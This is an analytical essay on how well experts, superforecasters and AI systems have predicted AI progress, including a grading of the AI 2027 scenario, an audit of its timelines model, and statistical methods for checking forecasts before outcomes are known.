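The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But better language models raise all these scores at once. If the four results are treated as one piece of evidence, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

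Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The superforecasters' caution helped them on climate technology, which both groups expected to advance faster than it did. Facilities that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. So the forecasters underestimated AI, but not technology in general.

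Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, and such rules suit those questions. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

A group with very different views did much better on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, a newsletter called the AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast the best AI scores at the end of the year. Half of the 421 respondents expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives their median forecasts:

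| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is the human expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

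Some respondents may have known that OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% early on, which makes their forecast less impressive. Still, they correctly expected a score of about 40% by the end of 2025. In August 2025, Todd forecast only 32% for the end of 2026, a year after the respondents' date. AI reached 94% by September 2026, close to the 97% Todd forecast for 2030.

Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too little progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise. On a steady trend, going from 10% to 20% takes about as long as going from 2% to 4%.

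A score above 50% can't double, so progress is better measured in odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems. Todd's forecast of 32% in 2026 and 97% in 2030 implies that the odds double about six times in four years. The actual rise from 40% to 94% was 4.6 doublings in about nine months, four times the forecast rate.

Todd made these forecasts for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and surveys every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and staff of policy think tanks. LEAP reports that 41 of its 76 computer scientists are professors, so the panel's errors don't come from a lack of qualified people.

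In late 2025, LEAP asked experts about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was 5 problems out of 15. With so few problems, a model whose true success rate is anywhere from 12% to 62% could plausibly get that result. The experts underestimated the recorded score, but the sample is too small to establish that AI was five years ahead of their expectations.

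### Unsolved problems in mathematics

In its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences took part, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

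The 28-year gap is huge, but it partly reflects how people answer questions about dates. In the same survey, a change of wording moved the forecast date of full automation by 56 years. A median of 2054 also allows for some chance of an early solution, about 4% by September 2026 if the chance is the same every year.

Forecasters who answered later were also surprised. In 2025 Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave it a 5% chance of happening that year. This is close to the 4% above, but over about six months instead of 21. At a constant rate, 5% in six months implies a median of about seven years, so these forecasters expected a solution much sooner than the researchers had in 2024.

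Todd had expected FrontierMath to take longer to solve, and thought that coming up with new ideas might be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers. Someone could have been right about how long the benchmark would take and still have been wrong about how hard new ideas would be.

### Revenue and other real-world effects

Most of the revenue forecasts were also too low.

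| Forecaster | Annualised revenue of | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027* | the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Todd | leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | possibly too high |

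The AI Digest respondents' median revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. Much of this error came from the survey, which gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion that included an out-of-date number for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. Revenue then grew by a factor of 4.8, while the median forecast implied 3.4, which accounts for the other factor of 1.4. Correcting these forecasters as if they had underestimated growth by half would therefore be a mistake.

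Some forecasts of AI's wider effects were too low and others too high. Most LEAP forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Someone who had raised every forecast because of the benchmark results would have done worse on these questions.

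The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses, 57% if each counts as half a hit, and 67% if they count as hits. For the ten predictions from 2025, the range is wider, from 20% to 70%, because five were partial hits. The same people choose and grade the predictions, though they publish a reason for every grade.

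Even with an independent grader, a 48% hit rate would be hard to interpret, because hit-or-miss grades don't show how likely the authors thought each event was. That rate would be excellent if each event had a 10% chance and poor if each was nearly certain. The reasons for the misses are more informative. The authors found that they often had the direction right but the date wrong, as when they predicted in 2023 that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. They did better on products and company behaviour than on investment and geopolitics, but the last two categories had only four predictions each.

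### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* described a whole sequence of events, so it can be roughly right about the order and wrong about the speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, therefore estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. One way to calculate this is

pace of progress = time a change took in the scenario / time it took in reality

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June. OpenAI had reached that valuation by October, so two months of the scenario took about six months in reality, or about one third of the predicted pace.

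In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. The figure depends on how they average the predictions. In the scenario, AI automates coding 21 months after publication, so dividing 21 months by the pace gives a date:

| Method of averaging | Pace | Coding automated by |
|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 |
| By category, highest result | 66% | December 2027 |
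| Mean of individual predictions | 75% | August 2027 |
| Median of individual predictions | 84% | May 2027 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category, which stops a topic with many predictions from dominating the result. With the same grades, someone who used the median prediction could expect automated coding 11 months earlier than someone who used the lowest average.

The grade for a single metric can also change without new data. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the scenario's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors originally published, which contained an error. Coding uplift was behind schedule mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its early 2025 level.

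By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. Revenue helps explain why the grade depends on when people check. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was only slightly ahead of the scenario ($20 billion against $18 billion), but by September 2026 the largest company was earning 1.7 times the projected amount.

The scenario showed its authors' most likely year, and their medians were later, so a pace below 100% doesn't mean their forecasts were too fast on average. The grades also don't imply that the pace will stay constant. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, which moved the dates for the scenario's final stage (automated coding to superintelligence) from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030. Grading the early predictions can't test the scenario's boldest claim, that automated coding leads to superintelligence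 within about a year.

### How much evidence the misses provide

Forecasters underestimated AI progress on MATH, MMLU, FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon. These errors are strongly correlated because the same models set the records on all five, so even dozens of such questions have an effective sample size of only one or two.

Astral Codex Ten describes two ways to interpret the misses. Some experts see one large correlated failure, in which people underestimated AI progress from 2022 to 2026. On this view, good forecasters will sometimes be wrong, and there is no reason to expect their next error to be in the same direction. Others think the usual method fails for AI. Successful forecasters normally start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly, but people who reasoned from a big idea, such as steady gains from more computing power, did better on AI.

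If the forecasts were too low because of a single surprise, people who made new forecasts after seeing it should have been too high about as often as too low. But LEAP's forecasts in late 2025 and spring 2026 were too low again, although the panel had seen the earlier surprises. If the 2022 tournament and these two surveys count as three independent tests, unbiased forecasters would have a one-in-eight chance of being too low in all three. The repeated low forecasts are some evidence for a lasting bias, but the AI Digest respondents' forecasts for 2025 were fairly accurate, which is evidence against a bias that affects everybody.

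The choice of questions also exaggerates the pattern. Question writers prefer benchmarks that AI still fails, because a solved benchmark leaves nothing to forecast. The best score on record also can't go down, so a forecaster who expects little change can only err by guessing too low. Questions about how often companies abandon AI projects, or how long AI takes to reach hospitals, might show the opposite bias.

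A forecaster with a good overall record may still be biased on AI questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The study found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

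### Whether short-range skill carries over

One way to forecast when AI will automate research is to trust the forecasters who have been right so far. The tournament tested a related idea by comparing participants' short-range accuracy with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others.

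This shows that the short-range scores don't favour either view of the risk, but accuracy may still be useful over long periods, because nobody yet knows which view is right. A real relationship could also have been hard to detect. If only a quarter of the variation in measured accuracy came from skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would appear as 0.15, about the smallest that a sample of 169 people can distinguish from zero.

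The AI Digest survey gave a similar result. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The two groups could forecast benchmarks equally well and still disagree about the milestone because, as Epoch AI explains, not everyone who expects a long wait expects benchmarks to rise slowly. Some, including Ege Erdil, think instead that high scores mean less than they seem to. A record on benchmark questions can count against people who expect slow benchmark progress, but it is very weak evidence about those who doubt what the scores mean.

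Studies of ordinary political forecasting show that forecasters have some skill at predicting events at least a year ahead. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. In Tetlock's older study, experts were less accurate on questions three to five years ahead than on those one or two years ahead. Open Philanthropy found that this decline in accuracy was smaller than people often suggest.

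But Tetlock's long-range questions were about events such as a party keeping its majority or a country's growth speeding up. Events like these have happened many times, so a forecaster could start from a base rate. An Automated Coder has no such base rate, so skill at finding and adjusting base rates may not carry over to forecasting one.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI can now answer short-range questions about as well as top human forecasters. In the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, which scores forecasts of world events over about four months, AI systems came first, second and fifth. One person built the winning bot in under 150 hours. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks AI is now close to competing with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that it couldn't. He still regards such tournaments as more like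 exhibition matches than strict comparisons, and the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and estimated how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. The objection is sound, even though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

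Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price on a prediction market, and an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than they would have by copying the price they saw, and that none demonstrably did better. If an AI matches superforecasters on such questions, its score may therefore reflect the market's accuracy more than its own forecasting ability. No market has a long record of pricing AI milestones correctly, so a system that relies on prices would have little reliable information to copy when forecasting them.

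FutureEval, Metaculus's tournament series, avoids the outdated human baseline by having ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots at the same time. In the table, a score of zero means that a team of the ten best bots did as well as the professionals, and a negative score means it did worse.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
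| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score, which does not show whether the professional team or the bot team was better. The gap was even smaller in summer, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weaker forecasters made the team much worse.

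These results don't yet cover the forecasts that matter most for AI milestones. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts there told Astral Codex Ten that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. Like people, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Asking a system to assume that a fast-progress view is correct doesn't solve this, because the system just raises all its estimates for AI without working out what the assumption implies. Nobody has yet had time to test competent AI forecasters over several years.

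### Correcting a forecaster for past errors

If a forecaster has been too slow about AI, we should probably move their next forecast earlier. It is hard to decide how far, because some of the past error was probably bad luck that won't repeat.

Suppose past milestones arrived in half the time a forecaster expected, and the same forecaster now expects one in 24 months. Correcting for the whole error would give 12 months. Let B be the typical size of a forecaster's lasting bias, and L the typical size of the luck that affects all of their questions in one period. Both measure the error on a scale where arriving twice as fast counts as one step. After T separate periods, the best share of the average error to correct for is

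B² / (B² + L²/T)

If B and L are equal, one period justifies correcting for half the error, which shortens a 24-month forecast to 17 months (24/√2). A second period with the same error raises the share to two-thirds and shortens the forecast to 15 months. Scoring 30 questions from one period doesn't help much, because the same luck affects them all. Someone who treated the 30 questions as 30 periods would correct for 97% of the error and forecast about 12 months.

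It is better to correct a forecast by multiplying its odds than its probability, because the result stays below 100%. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Multiplying both groups' odds by five would raise these to about 5% and 33%. But we can't choose a multiplier from the four AI results. All four events happened, so an infinite multiplier would score best, and it would raise every future forecast to 100%. A benchmark record may also be a poor reason to change a forecast about AGI, for the same reason that it can't settle the argument with Erdil.

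Correcting a forecast for the forecaster's past errors will overshoot if the forecaster has already adjusted for them. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had fixed both of the mistakes behind his earlier forecasts. He later forecast an 80% time horizon of six hours at the end of 2026, while most LEAP forecasters expected about three. METR's November results imply about 5.4 hours, so doubling Todd's forecast to make up for the FrontierMath error would have made it much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did between summer 2025 and spring 2026, so a correction based on the older answers would probably be too large for the newer ones.

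A uniform upward correction will also overshoot near a limit. The AI Digest respondents knew that benchmark scores often rise quickly once AI solves about half the problems, and they forecast 88% on SWE-Bench Verified. The result was 80.9%. Their forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld were too low, so raising all five forecasts by the same amount in odds would have improved those two but made the SWE-Bench Verified forecast worse.

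Company leaders' forecasts need a correction in the opposite direction, toward later dates. Todd observed that when leaders said six months, it usually meant 6 to 18. This could mean that they are up to 12 months late whatever the deadline, or that they take up to three times as long as they expect. In March 2025 Anthropic expected powerful AI by about early 2027, roughly 24 months later. Under the first rule, powerful AI should arrive by early 2028. Under the second, it could arrive as late as early 2031. Both rules fit the six-month claims equally well, and choosing between them would require a record of claims about events two or more years away.

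## Checking a forecast before any outcome is known

Nobody has a long enough record of AI milestone forecasts to judge new ones by, and someone who has to decide this year whether to trust a forecast for 2028 can't wait for that record to build up. They can still check whether the forecast's probabilities are consistent with each other, whether the model behind it works as intended, how well the forecasters answer questions with known answers, how well they predict each other's forecasts, and whether the measurable parts of the calculation are right. Failing any of these checks is a good reason to distrust a forecast, but a forecast can pass all five and still be wrong.

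### Coherent probabilities

The probability that a milestone arrives by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. A milestone that requires another can't be the more likely of the two. A reader can check a forecast by listing every probability the forecaster has given for related milestones and dates, and looking for pairs that break these rules.

Suppose a forecaster gives Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which requires SAR, a 50% chance of arriving by the same date. A trader could sell the forecaster a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if TED-AI arrives by then, and buy from the forecaster a 40-cent ticket that pays $1 if SAR does. The trader keeps at least 10 cents whatever happens, because the SAR ticket pays out whenever the TED-AI ticket does. Changing both forecasts to 45% would also improve the forecaster's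 total Brier score in every possible outcome, so the forecaster can correct the error without waiting for the result.

Probabilities that obey the rules may still imply something the forecaster doesn't believe. If a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance and TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, TED-AI must arrive by then in 83% of the cases where SAR does (0.50/0.60). If the forecaster also gives SAR a 40% chance by mid-2027, that leaves 20% for the second half of the year. Even if TED-AI follows by the end of the year in every case where SAR arrives by mid-2027, those cases account for only 40 of TED-AI's 50 percentage points. The other 10 must come from cases where SAR arrives in the second half, so TED-AI would have to follow within six months in at least half of them. A forecaster who thinks this step usually takes a year has to change one of the numbers.

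A group's forecasts can be incoherent even when each member's are coherent. AI Impacts' dates for automating every task and every occupation are 56 years apart, but different respondents answered each question. Asking the same people both questions, a few weeks apart, would show whether individuals also contradict themselves.

Coherent probabilities can still be too high or too low. A forecaster who gives SAR 6% and TED-AI 5% passes the coherence check, and so does one who gives them 60% and 50%. Both imply an 83% chance of TED-AI given SAR.

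### Auditing a model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a criticism of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. The model forecast when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extended METR's trend in time horizons. In 45% of that version's runs, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

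If the first doubling takes t months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, an infinite number of doublings takes

t + td + td² + … = t/(1 − d) months

The model's central estimate for the first doubling was 4.5 months, so with d = 0.9 the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. The choice of curve largely determined the forecast. AI would reach a horizon of one working year in 34 months if it started from 15 minutes, and in 45 months if it started from 15 nanoseconds. Lowering the starting point by a factor of 60 billion adds only 11 months, whereas with a constant doubling time it would add more than 13 years.

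The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. On this view, doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so they would be much slower for a much weaker AI. This defence of the curve is reasonable, but it makes the forecast depend mostly on the first doubling time and the 10% by which each later doubling shortens. The original model used exactly 10% in all these runs, with little evidence for that number.

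titotal also ran the model backwards to see what it implied about the past. It implied that in 2022 AI had made research slower than it would have been with no AI at all. The cause was a bug. The model assumed that AI was speeding up research by a factor of about 1.1 at the start and that a superhuman coder would speed it up by 8.5. Halfway between these, the code used the geometric mean:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

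Eli Lifland had meant to apply the geometric mean to the gain over working without AI, and then add one:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Fixing this bug made the median date nine months later. The authors say they would have found the bug if they had run the model backwards before publishing it.

The published description didn't always match the code either. The authors drew the curve in a widely shared graph separately, although it appeared to show the model's forecast. They meant each doubling in it to be 15% easier than the last, instead of the 10% in the model, and later found that the graph also had a bug. In the model's other version, the forecasters entered their own dates for when AI would reach the level of the best human experts. They used a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, to inform these dates, although the model seemed to take them directly from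 the curve. titotal at first said that the description left the forecasters' dates out, but withdrew that claim after the authors pointed to the table that contained them.

The AI Futures Project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Correcting everything the two critics found, along with a few smaller problems, moved the simpler version's median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The project added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuition. In their next model, they gave d a range with a median of 0.92. They still defend a curve that speeds up, because an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. They now think they should have given that curve more weight than 45%.

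Readers can do part of such an audit by changing one input at a time. The table starts from a horizon of 15 minutes, a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, later doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before, and a requirement of one working year. With these inputs, AI reaches the requirement in 34 months, not counting any help that AI gives to research.

| Input changed | Values tried | Months needed |
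|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 30 minutes or 7.5 minutes | 32 or 35 |
| Horizon required | 1.5 working months or 10 working years | 29 or 37 |
| Reduction in each doubling time | 15% or none | 26 or 58 |
| First doubling time | 2.5 months or 9 months | 19 or 67 |

The last two inputs matter most, so a forecaster should spend most of their time on them. Lifland and his co-author on the model, Nikola Jurkovic, disagreed 80-fold about the horizon required (10 years versus 1.5 months), but on this curve that changes the answer by only eight months. If doubling times stayed constant, the same disagreement would change it by 28 months.

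Changing one input at a time can also mislead. The authors recommend assuming a longer first doubling when the starting horizon is lower, and under that assumption halving the horizon adds five months instead of one. The most extreme answers come from changing several inputs together. A first doubling of 9 months, with no reduction in later doubling times, gives a total of 117 months, far outside the range in the table.

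Another way to find mistakes is to give a model simulated data for which the modeller knows the right answer. For a time-horizon model, the modeller could:

1. choose a true doubling time, such as seven months
2. generate horizons for a dozen imaginary AI models on that trend, with realistic random errors
3. run the method on those horizons and record its estimate and 90% interval
4. repeat this a thousand times and count how often the interval contains seven months.

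If the interval contains the true value only 600 times, it is much too narrow. In the election example with ten polls, a modeller who overlooks the polls' shared 2-point bias will calculate a 95% interval that contains the true vote share only about 60% of the time.

Test cases need to be demanding enough to reveal errors. If we ran the *AI 2027* model in a simulated world where AI never helps with research, its forecast date would be correct despite the bug, because the geometric mean of 1 and 1 is still 1. A simulated world where the speed-up grows from 1.1 to 8.5 would have revealed the bug.

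An audit can show that a model does what its authors intended, but not that the world works that way. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data about equally well, yet one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Simulated data wouldn't help us choose between them, since the modeller decides which curve generates the data. Correcting mistakes doesn't guarantee a more accurate date. Since the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts also point to 2027, the original median of August 2027 may turn out closer to the truth than the corrected one. Readers would still have been right to prefer the corrected model in 2025, because they had no reason to expect the bug to cancel out some other error.

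### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

When a forecasting model relies on expert judgment, we can test the experts. Risk analysts have done this for volcanoes, ice sheets and nuclear safety using Roger Cooke's classical model. The experts answer the questions the analyst cares about, along with others from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. They give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity.

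If an expert's percentiles are accurate, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest. The calibration score measures how surprising the actual pattern would be if the expert were accurate. With N questions, let sᵢ be the share of true values in each range and pᵢ the expected share. The analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

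and looks up the probability that an accurate expert would get a value at least that large by chance, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the score. An expert whose ten true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the ranges scores 0.83. One whose values fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores 0.002, because six of the ten lie outside what should be 90% intervals.

The information score is higher when an expert's distributions are narrower. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Calibration scores differ so much between experts that narrow intervals can't make up for poor calibration. In the example, the second expert would need an information score over 400 times the first's to get the same weight.

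Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined 530 experts in 49 studies and found that about three-quarters failed the calibration test at the usual 5% level. Luck doesn't explain the differences between the experts. When Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the experts in each panel a thousand times, the real panel's average calibration score beat 95% of the shuffled ones in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

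Whether weighting the better experts improves a forecast is more controversial. Analysts rarely learn the answers to the questions they care about, so they set the weights using about 80% of the known questions and test them on the rest. The weighted forecast scored higher on the product of calibration and information than an equal mixture of the experts' distributions in 42 of the 49 studies. But that product also determines the weights, and the weighted forecast scored higher because its distributions were narrower. Its average calibration score on the test questions was slightly worse (0.43) than the equal mixture's (0.54).

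The weights help less if all we want is a single best estimate. The median of the weighted mixture had errors 39% smaller than the average of the experts' medians. (The paper reports this as a 65% reduction, but 1.65 is the ratio of the old error to the new one.) An equally weighted mixture of whole distributions made the errors 32% smaller, so asking for full distributions provided most of the benefit. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of both mixtures were close to 200.

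Other researchers had found weaker results for performance weights. Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) reports that Robert Clemen found the weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and that Lin and Cheng found no significant difference across 40 studies. These researchers left out one question at a time and tested the weights on it. Colson and Cooke say this is unfair to the weights, because an expert who answered the missing question badly gets more weight when the weights are tested on it. The objection is correct, but Cooke has an interest in the method. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, McBride and colleagues, says the merits of such weights are still disputed.

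The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, analysts tested 20 experts on 16 questions with known answers, then set the weights using different sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight from at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on the set. An equally weighted mixture of the experts' distributions is a safer default for a small panel, perhaps excluding anyone whose intervals are far too narrow.

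METR could ask forecasters for percentiles of its next results before publishing them, and AI companies could do the same with internal measurements of uplift. If six of ten results fall outside a forecaster's 90% intervals, their range of dates for an Automated Coder (AC) is probably too narrow as well. But the calibration score assumes independent errors, and one unexpectedly strong model could push all ten results outside a good forecaster's intervals. Skill at forecasting benchmarks may also not carry over to forecasting the milestone.

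### Scoring people against each other

If a question has no answer yet, forecasters can be scored on how well they predict each other. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide forecasters with strong records into two groups that don't communicate. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group, and earns more the closer they get. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and answer well, the best way to predict its median is to work out the right answer.

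In a test of this, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a random draw. The table shows each group's typical error on a standardised scale, where more negative numbers are better.

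| Basis for prizes | Error of median forecasts | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Predicting the superforecasters' forecasts worked almost as well as predicting the outcome, although it was slightly worse across the full set of percentiles. But people and the panel they are trying to match can both check recent data on oil prices and infections. The panel has much less evidence to use on a question about AC in 2030.

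In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 pandemic policies would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the US reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and by the end of September that year there had been 317,000. The same people, under the same scoring, had badly underestimated the number of deaths, though this doesn't show that their ranking of the policies was wrong.

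Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters can also agree without doing any research. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They win if they all do careful research and answer 500 million, but also if they all answer zero. If everyone knows that one of them will always do the research, zero is no longer a safe answer. This solves the problem of forecasters skipping the research, but careful forecasters who rely on the same misleading evidence will still agree on a wrong number.

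A forecaster who spots the others' mistake may even lose by correcting it. Suppose someone believes AC has a 60% chance by 2030 but expects the other group's median to be 30%. If they care about being right, with weight α, and about the prize, with weight π, their best answer is

(α × 60% + π × 30%)/(α + π)

When the prize matters three times as much as being right, they should say 37.5%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect each other to be biased. That may be true for oil prices, but superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and anyone who knows this could earn more by matching their low forecasts. In the pandemic study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, though the differences were small.

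In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend scoring forecasters on long-range questions by how well they predict other forecasters' answers. This is a reasonable way to get people to think hard about a question that won't resolve for decades. But a high score shows only that a forecaster can predict the others, so it shouldn't increase our confidence in the number they agree on.

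The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, gives less of an advantage to popular answers. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. People score well if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted, and if their own predictions of the shares are accurate. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share/predicted share)

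where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose 40% of a group say that AC will arrive by 2030, when everyone had predicted that 25% would. Those who said yes score ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. Those who said no score ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, although they are the majority.

This method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who privately expects AC by 2030 should therefore guess that more people share that view than the group predicts, which makes "yes" their best answer. The argument assumes a large group whose members started with the same prior. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and others in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

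Prelec and colleagues later used the same idea to look for correct answers. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect many people to get it wrong. "No" is therefore more common than the group predicts, even when most people say yes. The method works here because a minority knows the answer. Nobody knows when AC will arrive, so an unexpectedly common forecast could just as easily be a fashionable mistake. If everyone honestly holds the same false belief, the truth serum will not reveal the error.

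### Testing the parts

Engineers who calculate the risk of a nuclear accident also have few outcomes to learn from. They list the ways in which a reactor's core could overheat and split each one into failures they can measure. For example, suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, each of its two backup generators fails to start 2% of the time, and the operators fail to restore power in time in a quarter of cases. The chance of core damage from this sequence is

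0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.000005 a year, or once in 200,000 years

Nobody could check that number by watching one reactor, but a plant can test its generators every month. The calculation is correct only if the generators fail independently. If a tenth of generator failures have a cause that disables both, such as bad fuel or a flood, the chance of losing both rises from 0.04% to about 0.23%, and the accident becomes almost six times as likely.

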